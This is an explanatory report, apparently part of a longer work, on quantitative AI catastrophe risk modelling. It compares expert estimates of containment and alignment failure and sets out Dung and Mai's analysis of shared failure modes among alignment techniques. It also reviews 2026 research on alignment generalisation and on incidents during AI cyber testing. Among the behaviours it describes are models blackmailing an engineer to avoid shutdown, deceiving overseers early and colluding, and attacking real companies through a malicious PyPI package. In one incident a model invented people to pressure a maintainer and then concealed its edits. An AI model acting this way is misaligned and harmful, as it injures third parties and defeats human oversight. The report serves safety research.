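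The weight on containment is harder to justify now. It favoured Goertzel partly because the AI systems of 2017 could recognise faces but were nowhere near outwitting people. The later experiments that Gruetzemacher cites weaken that argument, although researchers did catch the systems scheming, which is some support for Goertzel. But raising Bostrom's weight from 10% to 90% only moves the total from 0.25 to 0.29, because the two experts' figures for containment are so close. Nearly all of the fivefold gap between their totals comes from the two conditions about goals.

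### Where the disagreement doesn't matter

As with the three defence layers, halving any one of the three probabilities halves the total, from 0.51 to 0.26 on Bostrom's figures and from 0.10 to 0.05 on Goertzel's. The reduction is five times as large if Bostrom is right, which matters to someone deciding whether to spend money on AI safety or on malaria. For someone who has already chosen AI safety, all three halvings are equally good on either expert's figures, so the choice depends on what each one costs and what else it does.

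A funder who thinks in percentage points would first have to choose which expert's estimates to use. If three programmes each lower one of the probabilities by 0.1, the containment programme is best on Bostrom's figures, removing 17% of the risk, while the programme that helps humans give the AI safe goals is best on Goertzel's, removing 25%.

Barrett and Baum (2017), in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development*, give an example in which cost could decide between interventions. Governments could give up developing superintelligence, which might greatly reduce the risk but would be expensive to enforce and would sacrifice the technology's benefits. Safety research might also reduce the risk, at a much lower cost, so it could be the better choice. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*,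 reached a similar view of the language models of that time. He found that extreme measures might be unwarranted and favoured modest ones, such as watching for signs that AI systems were acquiring the characteristics needed for a takeover.

The experts' disagreement can still affect the ranking through cost. Alignment researchers would have to raise their chance of success from 10% to 55% to halve Bostrom's 0.9, but only from 60% to 80% to halve Goertzel's 0.4. If human values are as hard to teach as Bostrom thinks, halving the alignment term may cost the most of the three, and containment may be the better investment even though the formula treats the two alike.

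The rule also depends on how the tree is structured. ASI-PATH lists several measures that developers could build into a seed AI, including safe goals, goals that stay stable as the AI changes, and openness to further training. Barrett and Baum couldn't tell whether any one of these would be enough or all were necessary, so they labelled the connection "AND/OR?". Suppose there are four such measures and each fails half the time, independently of the others. If any one is enough, the effort fails about 6% of the time, and halving one measure's failure rate cuts this to 3%. If all four are necessary, the effort fails 94% of the time and the same improvement only lowers this to 91%, so the funder would need to improve all four.

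### When one safeguard weakens another

Confinement is the part of containment that developers build into the AI system itself, restricting its ability to affect the outside world. Stricter confinement should make containment less likely to fail, but Baum and colleagues point out that it could limit the AI's contact with people, making it harder to teach the AI human values. Bostrom has favoured strict isolation, even for the scientists on the project. Goertzel has argued for an open project because he thinks an AI that engages with human minds as it changes is less likely to go wrong.

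If confinement cuts the probability of containment failure by a fraction a and raises the probability of goal failure by a fraction b, then:

new total = old total × (1 − a) × (1 + b)

If an intervention cuts containment failure by a fraction a but raises goal failure by a fraction b, the total risk falls only if b is less than a ÷ (1 − a). For example, a 20% cut in containment failure lowers the total risk only if goal failure rises by less than 25%.

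How far goal failure can rise depends on where it starts, because no probability can exceed 1.

| | Bostrom's figures | Goertzel's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Goal failure before confinement | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Largest possible rise | 11% | 150% |
| Total before confinement | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Total after a 20% cut in containment failure and the largest rise | 0.46 | 0.20 |

On Bostrom's figures, confinement lowers the risk even if it makes teaching the AI human values impossible, because that teaching was already very unlikely to succeed. Confinement would double the risk on Goertzel's figures if it made the teaching impossible, and would raise the risk if it pushed the probability of goal failure above 0.5.

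So this choice does depend on who is right, and a planner who can't tell needs a way to combine the two views. Suppose strict confinement cuts the chance of containment failure by 20% but also halves the chance that humans succeed in giving the AI safe goals. On Bostrom's figures, the chance of safe goals falls from 10% to 5%, and total risk falls from 0.51 to 0.43. On Goertzel's figures, the chance of safe goals falls from 60% to 30%, and total risk rises from 0.10 to 0.14. If the planner thinks each expert has an even chance of being right about everything, confinement lowers the average total risk from 0.31 to 0.29. Confinement is worth doing if Bostrom has at least about a one in three chance of being right, because there is much more risk to remove if he is.

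If the planner averages the experts' inputs instead of their totals, the answer changes and confinement looks slightly harmful. The average inputs are 0.55 for containment, 0.65 for goals and 0.725 for self-correction, which give a total of 0.259 without confinement and 0.263 with it. Averaging the inputs treats the three disputes as independent, so that Bostrom might be right about containment while Goertzel is right about goals. That is reasonable if the disputes are unrelated, but if they all depend on one question, such as how much AI minds will resemble human ones, the planner should average the totals. Barrett and Baum warn more generally that combining experts' estimates can hide differences in their assumptions.

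They also recommend estimating what better information would be worth. If the planner could find out which expert was right and use confinement only if it was Bostrom, the average total risk of catastrophe would be 0.27 instead of 0.29, so settling the question would be worth up to two percentage points of risk. Studying the side effect directly might be cheaper. Baum and colleagues suggest that a confined AI could perhaps learn from a large record of human decisions and ethical reflection, in which case confinement might do little harm to its values.

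According to *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, delaying a seed AI leaves more time to learn how to make its goals safe, but faster hardware could by then make its self-improvement quicker and harder to contain. A delay that cuts the probability of goal failure by 20% reduces the overall risk only if the probability of containment failure rises by less than 25%. That probability could rise by as much as 67% on Bostrom's figures and 100% on Goertzel's, so neither expert's figures guarantee that the delay would help.

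### What newer models have added

Baum and colleagues called for formal surveys of more experts, and several now exist. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that experts gave at least a 10% probability of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk, if current trends continue. Its examples of catastrophic harm are more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion, a much lower bar than a superintelligence taking over the world. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asks AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public about the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Such totals help show how much to spend on AI risk overall, but a funder choosing between containment and alignment needs estimates for the separate conditions.

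Some newer models do estimate separate steps, mostly for cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) divides an attack scenario into parts, such as how often attackers try, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage results. Historical data provide a baseline, and experts judge how much an AI model's benchmark scores should change the estimate for each part. The method produces a range for the annual damage and shows which steps are bottlenecks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to AI-assisted hacking and multiplies the probabilities of the steps, much as Baum and colleagues did.

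*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, finds that most current risk models assume the steps are independent and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. But the number of pairs of steps that could be linked grows quickly, from 10 with five steps to 45 with ten.

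A Bayesian network, a diagram of how some probabilities depend on others, can include such links. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends these networks over fault trees, partly because they let experts give plausible ranges instead of single numbers. A network version of ASI-PATH could represent the side effect with an arrow from confinement to goal failure, but someone would still have to estimate how strong the effect is.

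EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability* is an attempt to model a feedback loop, which standard Bayesian networks can't represent. As AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, "uncooperative" work makes later systems harder to oversee, while cooperative work helps people find and fix misbehaviour. In the central case, the uncooperative share of the work starts at 5% and settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats any share above 10% as high risk, a threshold it calls somewhat arbitrary, and looks for single changes that would keep the share below it.

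| Change to one part of the model | Size of change needed |
|---|---|
| More monitoring | about 3 times as much |
| Faster fixing of known problems | about 6 times as fast |
| Less uncooperative work produced by accident | about half as much |

In EleutherAI's model, the uncooperative share never falls below about 8%, however fast developers fix known problems, because they can fix only what they have found. In ASI-PATH, by contrast, the risk is a simple product, so perfecting any one safeguard removes all of it. A funder who believed EleutherAI's model would have reason to pay for better detection before very fast repairs, unless detection cost far more.

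Several of the most important numbers in this model are also uncertain, because EleutherAI had only weak evidence for them. The model assumes that all misbehaviour can spread to later systems. If only a tenth of it can, the uncooperative share ends up at about 1.5%. The model also assumes that corrections never fall on cooperative work by mistake, so it can't be used to estimate the harm from heavy-handed control.

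Researchers have made less progress in quantifying the risk of catastrophes other than cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues describe most work on catastrophic AI risk as still primarily qualitative. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps the steps from hazard to harm for six kinds of risk, including sudden and gradual loss of control, but does not estimate probabilities. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) again uses a chain of six conditions, and cites Barrett and Baum, but it also distinguishes steps that take minutes to a couple of weeks from steps that take months or years, which would give people more time to intervene.

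Nobody can check any of these models against past catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues suggest running several models with different assumptions and comparing the results. They consider it a good sign if models that disagree widely about the expected damage still rank the interventions in the same order. They also argue that a model can be good enough for setting priorities but not for deciding whether a system is safe. A model that leaves out many scenarios may still identify the most useful intervention among those it covers, but its estimate of the total damage will probably be too low to rely on when deciding whether to release a system.

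## Seven alignment techniques and the failures they share

The comparison so far has treated alignment research as a single safeguard, but it covers many techniques. Developers often use several on the same model so that one can succeed where another fails. This only helps if the techniques have different weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) examines how much the failure conditions of seven well-known techniques overlap.

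They considered only methods that make a model safe through its training or design, and set aside monitoring, safety tests and governance. Their comparison therefore can't show whether alignment deserves more money than oversight or deployment gating. They describe the excluded approaches as promising additions because these work so differently from the methods they compared.

### The techniques and how they could fail

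The first three techniques fit easily into how companies already train models, while the last two are still proposals for building AI differently.

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people judge a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF): an AI system does some or all of the judging, following a written set of principles known as a constitution.
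- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will end up outperforming its supervisor.
- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- Representation engineering: researchers find the patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them.
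- Scientist AI: developers build a system that explains observations and answers questions, with no goals of its own to pursue in the world.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can do, developers train a stronger system on the combined result, and the cycle repeats.

Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They chose seven failure modes general enough to affect very different techniques.

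- Safety tax: making the system safe costs more performance, money or time than developers are willing or able to give up.
- Capability jumps: AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden leaps.
- Early deception: models start pretending to be aligned at an early stage of development.
- Collusion: AI systems that should be checking one another work together against the people in charge.
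- Emergent misalignment: training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas.
- Hard evaluation: judging a piece of work is about as difficult as doing it.
- Dangerous generalisation: a model behaves well in training, but what it has learned leads to harmful behaviour in new situations.

The table gives their verdicts. "Yes" means that the technique is vulnerable to the condition.

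| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
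| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Dung and Mai ran no experiments. They reached these verdicts by arguing from other people's research, and they call the analysis highly exploratory and uncertain. Some verdicts follow almost directly from how a technique works. In RLHF, people give all the feedback, so the model has no AI supervisor to collude with. Other verdicts depend on analogy. Debate is supposed to let people supervise systems far more capable than themselves, but gorillas couldn't judge a debate between humans in any format, so Dung and Mai think it plausible that human judges would also fail at some point. They had little evidence on whether RLAIF is vulnerable to emergent misalignment, because the original experiments mostly used OpenAI's models and outsiders don't know whether OpenAI trains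 those with AI feedback. They marked RLAIF as vulnerable because it changes a model in much the same way as RLHF does.

The table doesn't include the probability of each condition or the probability that a technique fails under it. A technique with two weaknesses could be less safe than one with five, if its two are much more likely to cause a failure.

The table shows that the three cheapest feedback methods add little to one another. RLHF is vulnerable to five of the seven conditions, and RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are vulnerable to the same five plus collusion, so a developer who adds both to RLHF is still exposed to the original five. A 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, cited by Dung and Mai, gives this worry some experimental support. It examined a model with a "backdoor", a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase.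 RLHF, further training on good answers, and training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour could all be used together and still fail to remove the backdoor.

### Where the paper disagrees with itself

Dung and Mai (2025) appeared as a preprint in October 2025, and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI published the final version in its conference proceedings in July 2026. The two versions have the same verdicts and nearly the same wording. In both, the table is inconsistent with the text on two of the techniques.

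| Technique | Condition | Verdict in the table | Verdict in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Early deception | Not vulnerable | May be vulnerable |
| Iterated amplification | Collusion | Not vulnerable | May be vulnerable |
| Scientist AI | Capability jumps | Unclear | Vulnerable |

The text is probably the better guide, because it gives reasons. Iterated amplification could still produce systems more capable than people, and the systems working on different parts of a task might deceive their supervisor or collude. Goals might emerge in a sufficiently capable Scientist AI. Even a superintelligent chatbot without goals could manipulate people or help someone who wanted to do harm.

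These differences affect one of the paper's recommendations. Dung and Mai call Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising because they have the fewest failure modes. Iterated amplification has two in the table, the same as representation engineering, but four in the text. If the text's count is right, representation engineering, which needs far fewer resources, looks better.

The paper is also inconsistent about representation engineering. One sentence in the discussion implies that the technique avoids dangerous generalisation, but the table and the detailed analysis both list this as a weakness. The detailed analysis is again more convincing. According to it, using representation engineering in training may teach a model to deceive more effectively instead of making it honest.

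### What a common cause does to the arithmetic

Dung and Mai use two extreme cases to show why shared weaknesses matter. In both, ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and harm occurs only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of harm is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail together, the probability is 10%, the same as with a single safeguard.

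Real safeguards are likely to fall somewhere in between. Suppose that 5% of each safeguard's failures come from a single common cause that defeats all ten at once, and the rest are independent. The common cause then occurs with probability 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. The chance that all the safeguards fail is:

chance that all fail = k + (1 − k) × rⁿ

Here k is the probability of the common cause (0.005), r is the probability that a safeguard fails independently of the others when the common cause is absent (about 0.095), and n is the number of safeguards.

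| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 71 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 170 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 197 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 200 |

With ten safeguards, the common cause makes total failure about 50 million times more likely, even though it accounts for only 5% of each safeguard's failures. The first three safeguards provide most of the protection, and the last six together make almost no difference.

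This changes what is worth funding for someone who counts halvings of risk. Halving every safeguard's independent failures would leave the risk at about 1 in 200, while halving the probability of the common cause would cut it to 1 in 400.

The case for using many safeguards also weakens. Dung and Mai compare their ten safeguards with a single technique that fails 1% of the time. The ten are vastly better if their failures are independent, but only twice as good if the common cause accounts for 5% of their failures. Above 10%, the single technique is better.

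The 5% is an assumption for this example. Dung and Mai don't estimate this share for alignment techniques, and their table can only suggest where there might be a common cause.

### Choosing a technique for its differences

If techniques can fail together, a funder can't judge a new one by its reliability alone. Suppose a developer already uses a technique that fails 10% of the time, and a funder can pay to develop one of two additions. One resembles the existing technique and fails 5% of the time, only when the existing one fails too. The other works differently and fails 30% of the time, independently of the existing technique.

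| Addition | Fails overall | Fails when the existing technique has failed | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar technique | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| Different technique | 30% | 30% | 3% |

The different technique fails six times as often, yet it leaves less risk. The value of an added technique depends on how well it performs in the cases that the existing technique gets wrong, just as the sequential attributable fraction counts only the cases that remain after removing earlier causes. Dung and Mai also conclude that research should often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that resembles what developers already use.

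The main example combines debate with representation engineering. Capability jumps, collusion, emergent misalignment and hard evaluation threaten debate but not representation engineering. Representation engineering works on a model's internal activity, so it doesn't need anyone to judge whether an answer is right. It could also suppress the internal "personas" that researchers have linked to emergent misalignment. Early deception is the main threat to representation engineering, because a model that learns to deceive before researchers apply the technique might evade it. Debate could expose the deception, since the honest side can win in idealised mathematical models of debate. Dangerous generalisation is the only one of the seven conditions that clearly threatens both.

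But this shows only that most single conditions wouldn't defeat both techniques. Representation engineering and debate could still both fail if models became deceptive early and also colluded. That combination is plausible, because a model that hides its aims from its developers might well cooperate with a copy of itself to keep them hidden.

It is also unclear whether debate can be added to ordinary training. Dung and Mai know of no highly capable general system that uses debate, and they recommend much more research on combining it with ordinary training. They think the leading AI companies are well placed to do this research because those companies already have the infrastructure.

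Judging by the table alone, Scientist AI and representation engineering would be an even better pair, because no condition clearly threatens both. Dung and Mai don't recommend this pair because they say it would take substantial research to find out whether Scientist AI can be combined with methods designed for ordinary models. Scientist AI also has a high safety tax.

### The safety tax

A technique's safety tax matters because developers may skip the technique if the tax is high. Dung and Mai give the extreme example of a proposal to build nothing better than the AI systems of 2010. Systems that weak couldn't cause a catastrophe, but the proposal would fail because there is so much to gain from ignoring it. Dung and Mai also expect Scientist AI to produce substantially less capable systems than ordinary training for the foreseeable future. Iterated amplification is expensive because a person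 has to split up every task. Companies afraid of falling behind their competitors are unlikely to accept either the weaker systems or the added expense.

The safety tax differs from the other six conditions because it can prevent a technique from being used at all. A company that found Scientist AI too expensive could still use representation engineering, but that alone would leave it exposed to early deception and dangerous generalisation.

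If an expensive technique would prevent 90% of catastrophes from the systems that use it, but developers use it in only a fifth of dangerous systems, it would prevent 18% of catastrophes overall. A cheap technique that prevents only 30%, but that every developer uses, would do more good. Making the expensive technique perfect would raise its share to 20%, while persuading developers to use it in two fifths of dangerous systems would raise it to 36%.

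This supports Dung and Mai's view that political action to make developers more willing and able to pay is crucial. They also suggest that publicly funded projects could pursue Scientist AI or iterated amplification, since such projects don't face the same competitive pressure. They consider Scientist AI the more tractable of the two because it doesn't depend on human labour for each task and has no obvious performance limit.

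A funder might also pay to develop a technique that nobody needs yet. Dung and Mai point to proposals for AI agents designed not to resist being shut down. If resistance to shutdown became a serious problem in ordinary models, having an alternative ready would be valuable. Developers would take on the alignment tax only then, when they had a stronger reason to accept it.

Inexpensive techniques can still make a model less useful. Dung and Mai saw no evidence that representation engineering significantly reduces performance. More recently, in *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained small add-ons that change how a model behaves while it is running. Some were steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, as in representation engineering. Others were small sets of extra weights. The training texts reflected a constitution and included no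 harmful requests, but the add-ons still made models better at resisting attempts to get around their safeguards, especially in long conversations. Strengthening the add-ons improved this resistance but made the models less likely to comply with harmless requests. Developers can therefore choose how much usefulness to give up for safety, and a company under pressure from competitors could choose to give up very little.

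### Does alignment training carry over to new situations?

Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable to dangerous generalisation. Scientist AI is the exception, only because it doesn't rely on alignment training. No combination of the other six would remove this weakness, so it is the strongest candidate for a common cause of failure. Dung and Mai had to treat dangerous generalisation as a theoretical possibility, but several experiments in 2026 measured how well alignment training carries over to situations unlike those in training.

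*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why earlier Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail in one of Anthropic's tests. In the test's fictional scenario, a company plans to shut the model down, and the model discovers that it could blackmail the engineer responsible. The researchers trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of data, then measured how often each version blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in three test scenarios. Anthropic had done the model's basic training before it published the blackmail scenario, so the model couldn't have read about that test.

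| Training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

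The advice data worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas similar to the test, even though it contained about 1/28 as much text and looked much less like the test. In the advice data, the model discusses a user's dilemma in an ordinary chat, while in the test the model faces the dilemma itself and can act on its decision, for example by sending emails.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran automated audits of a wider range of behaviour. Training on dilemmas similar to the test didn't reduce misalignment on these audits, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic's released models showed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company had trained on test-like dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on such dilemmas.

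Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like cases risky, because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer. If a developer trains a model to pass the tests that decide its release, alignment training and deployment gating can fail together. A funder who counted them as two independent safeguards would underestimate the risk.

The success of the advice data depended heavily on the last step in making it, when Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution more closely. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. Another team could easily leave out this step and conclude that the method doesn't work.

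Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. Training on a large collection of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't written to be about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless.

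OpenAI had less success with a related method. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, compared three copies of a model similar in size to OpenAI's o4-mini. One copy read 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose to behave well, another read the same number about AI systems that choose to behave badly, and the third read neither. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training. On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies differed as expected. On more realistic conversations, the two that had read documents mostly scored about the same. When the copies acted as agents, carrying out tasks with tools, all three were indistinguishable on average.

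The two companies' results may be compatible. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of documents, while Anthropic saw clear improvements from as few as 14 million tokens of stories, so the amount of text probably doesn't explain the difference. The kind of document and the training that follows may both matter. Anthropic's later training rewarded harmless behaviour, which could have reinforced what the model had learned from the documents. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents.

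OpenAI has produced broader improvements by rewarding good behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction. They compared this model with one that received the same amount of training on standard data. The new model did better on 44 of 53 tests built separately by other researchers or teams, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

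A stricter version of the experiment used only conversations about health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks. The rewards seem to have been essential, because when Jagadeesh and colleagues used the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on any of the ten tests they checked.

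They also trained models to give bad medical advice, to see whether this would cause emergent misalignment. A model with no prior reinforcement learning lost 0.36 points on a general alignment test scored from 0 to 1, while the model trained on beneficial traits lost only 0.08. Feedback training may therefore protect against emergent misalignment more than Dung and Mai's table suggests. But we can't tell from this comparison whether the beneficial traits were responsible, because a large amount of ordinary reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

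Models that behave well in training can also have different values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different specifications, which describe how a model should behave, and then gave both the same alignment training. The models could still end up with different values, which a developer who looked only at the alignment training could not predict. But the result suggests that developers can influence how a model generalises, and Li and colleagues used the method to substantially reduce misbehaviour in scenarios like the blackmail test.

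Experience with more recent models is less encouraging. In December, seven months after Kutasov and colleagues reported their results, Lindsey (2026) wrote from within Anthropic, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training methods generalise well, which is compatible with Lindsey's observation that such efforts often fall short.

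Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside models, has shifted towards detecting misalignment that models don't put into words. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor that reads it may miss more. Methods that inspect a model's internal activity have different weaknesses from methods that read its output, and Dung and Mai recommend looking for such differences.

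### What the evidence implies for tractability

The allocation rule uses halvings of the chance that alignment fails in any situation that could lead to catastrophe. Most of those situations won't resemble a test, so the blackmail test and its two companions may make alignment research look more tractable than it is. On those tests, only 3 million tokens of well-chosen text were enough to cut the failure rate from 22% to 1%, which is more than four halvings.

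Suppose that a fifth of dangerous misbehaviour happens in situations similar to a particular test, and that training on test-like cases removes 95% of it without affecting the rest. Total misbehaviour falls by only 19%, or about a third of a halving. A method that halved misbehaviour everywhere would therefore reduce the total more, although its test score would look far less impressive. A funder comparing alignment projects should ask for results on tests that the researchers didn't use to develop their method.

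By that standard, the advice data and the beneficial-trait training are good evidence that broad improvements are possible at a modest cost, but OpenAI's experiment with documents and Lindsey's assessment are good reasons not to expect them from every project. Even the successful experiments don't show how many halvings remain. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with small and mid-sized models, and they say their audits can't rule out scenarios in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.

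Improving measurable behaviour is also getting easier because AI systems can do some of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery, that already have public benchmarks. Each attempt trained the target model for about half an hour on a single chip. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They did better than the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

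If AI agents can make this kind of progress cheaply, human researchers working on the same problems will add less. Chen and colleagues contrast these problems with scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily judge), where no benchmark can reliably show whether a method works. Dung and Mai class debate, weak-to-strong generalisation and iterated amplification as scalable oversight, so making measurable failures cheaper to fix may do little to make those three techniques cheaper to develop.

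## What would have prevented the AI testing incidents of 2026

In 2026 several AI companies and one government institute discovered that models they were testing for hacking ability had attacked real people and organisations. The damage was small, and the investigators published a lot about how the attacks happened, so we can draw causal pies for real failures and ask which safeguards would have prevented them.

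### What the models did

The incidents Anthropic disclosed happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a secret piece of data on a target computer. Testers use these exercises to learn how much a model could help an attacker. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three that the company had found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth and analysed the first three in more depth. In all four, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

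- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it before PyPI removed it less than an hour later, and the model went on to get into a security company's live database. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies checking new packages.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, downloading user records and altering or deleting some of them.
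- An internal research model got into an outside company's system after its own target had shut down on schedule. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but the command for ending the exercise didn't work. It then got into a third party's machine, changed some settings and read one person's personal information.

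By the end of July Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave the models it was testing internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models in late July. In 10 of them, a model took action against real people or organisations. Nine of the 10 involved Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times, and the other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no harm from the attempt. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Anthropic found no such concealment in its own four incidents.

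*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) analyses this incident for AISI and cites similar ones at Meta and Google. Google's model gained access to three outside systems. Meta's case involved its Muse Spark 1.1 model in a test by an outside firm. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that the tests by Anthropic and Meta were online by accident and AISI's on purpose. He thinks their common failure was that nobody was monitoring them.

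### Which conditions were necessary

In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told they were in a sealed simulation, so they could arguably assume that whatever they found was part of it. In September the company revised that view, concluding that the models had acted recklessly and that their reasoning was biased towards continuing. But an incident can be both kinds of failure, because the open connection and the model's behaviour can both be parts of the same sufficient cause.

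The table lists whether removing one condition, with the rest unchanged, would have prevented each incident. Answers marked "inferred" are conclusions drawn from the published facts. The others rest on the investigators' own tests or judgements.

| Condition removed | Mythos 5, PyPI package | Opus 4.7 | Research model | Early Opus 4.6 | Mythos 5, AISI test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to act recklessly | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
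| Discounting evidence that the target was real | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | Probably not (inferred) |
| Internet access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (inferred) |
| Safeguards switched off | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| Nobody stopping the run in time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| *Was the model already released?* | Probably not (inferred) | Probably not (inferred) | No | No | Yes, to invited users |

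All five conditions have an attributable fraction of 100% for the PyPI incident, so five teams could each truthfully say that their safeguard would have prevented it.

Blocking internet access is the measure that would most clearly have prevented these incidents. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, and everything AISI recorded took place on the live internet. But isolation can fail. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI's models had broken out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

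The relevant safeguards are mainly classifiers, programs that block a model from helping with hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had switched them off on purpose in both its own incidents and AISI's. Anthropic ran its classifiers on the records of the first three incidents and found that they would have blocked all three. But the classifiers reacted to the exercise's opening instructions, before the model had done anything wrong. Leaving them on would have prevented the incidents by stopping the tests from running, so it is little help to testers who need to know what a model can do without classifiers.

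Anthropic's runs each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, which left plenty of time to intervene. The company has since built monitors that can halt a run in progress, and found that they reliably catch this kind of behaviour. At AISI, a general security system detected unusual data leaving the network three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI says that monitoring designed for the exercise could have caught the behaviour sooner.

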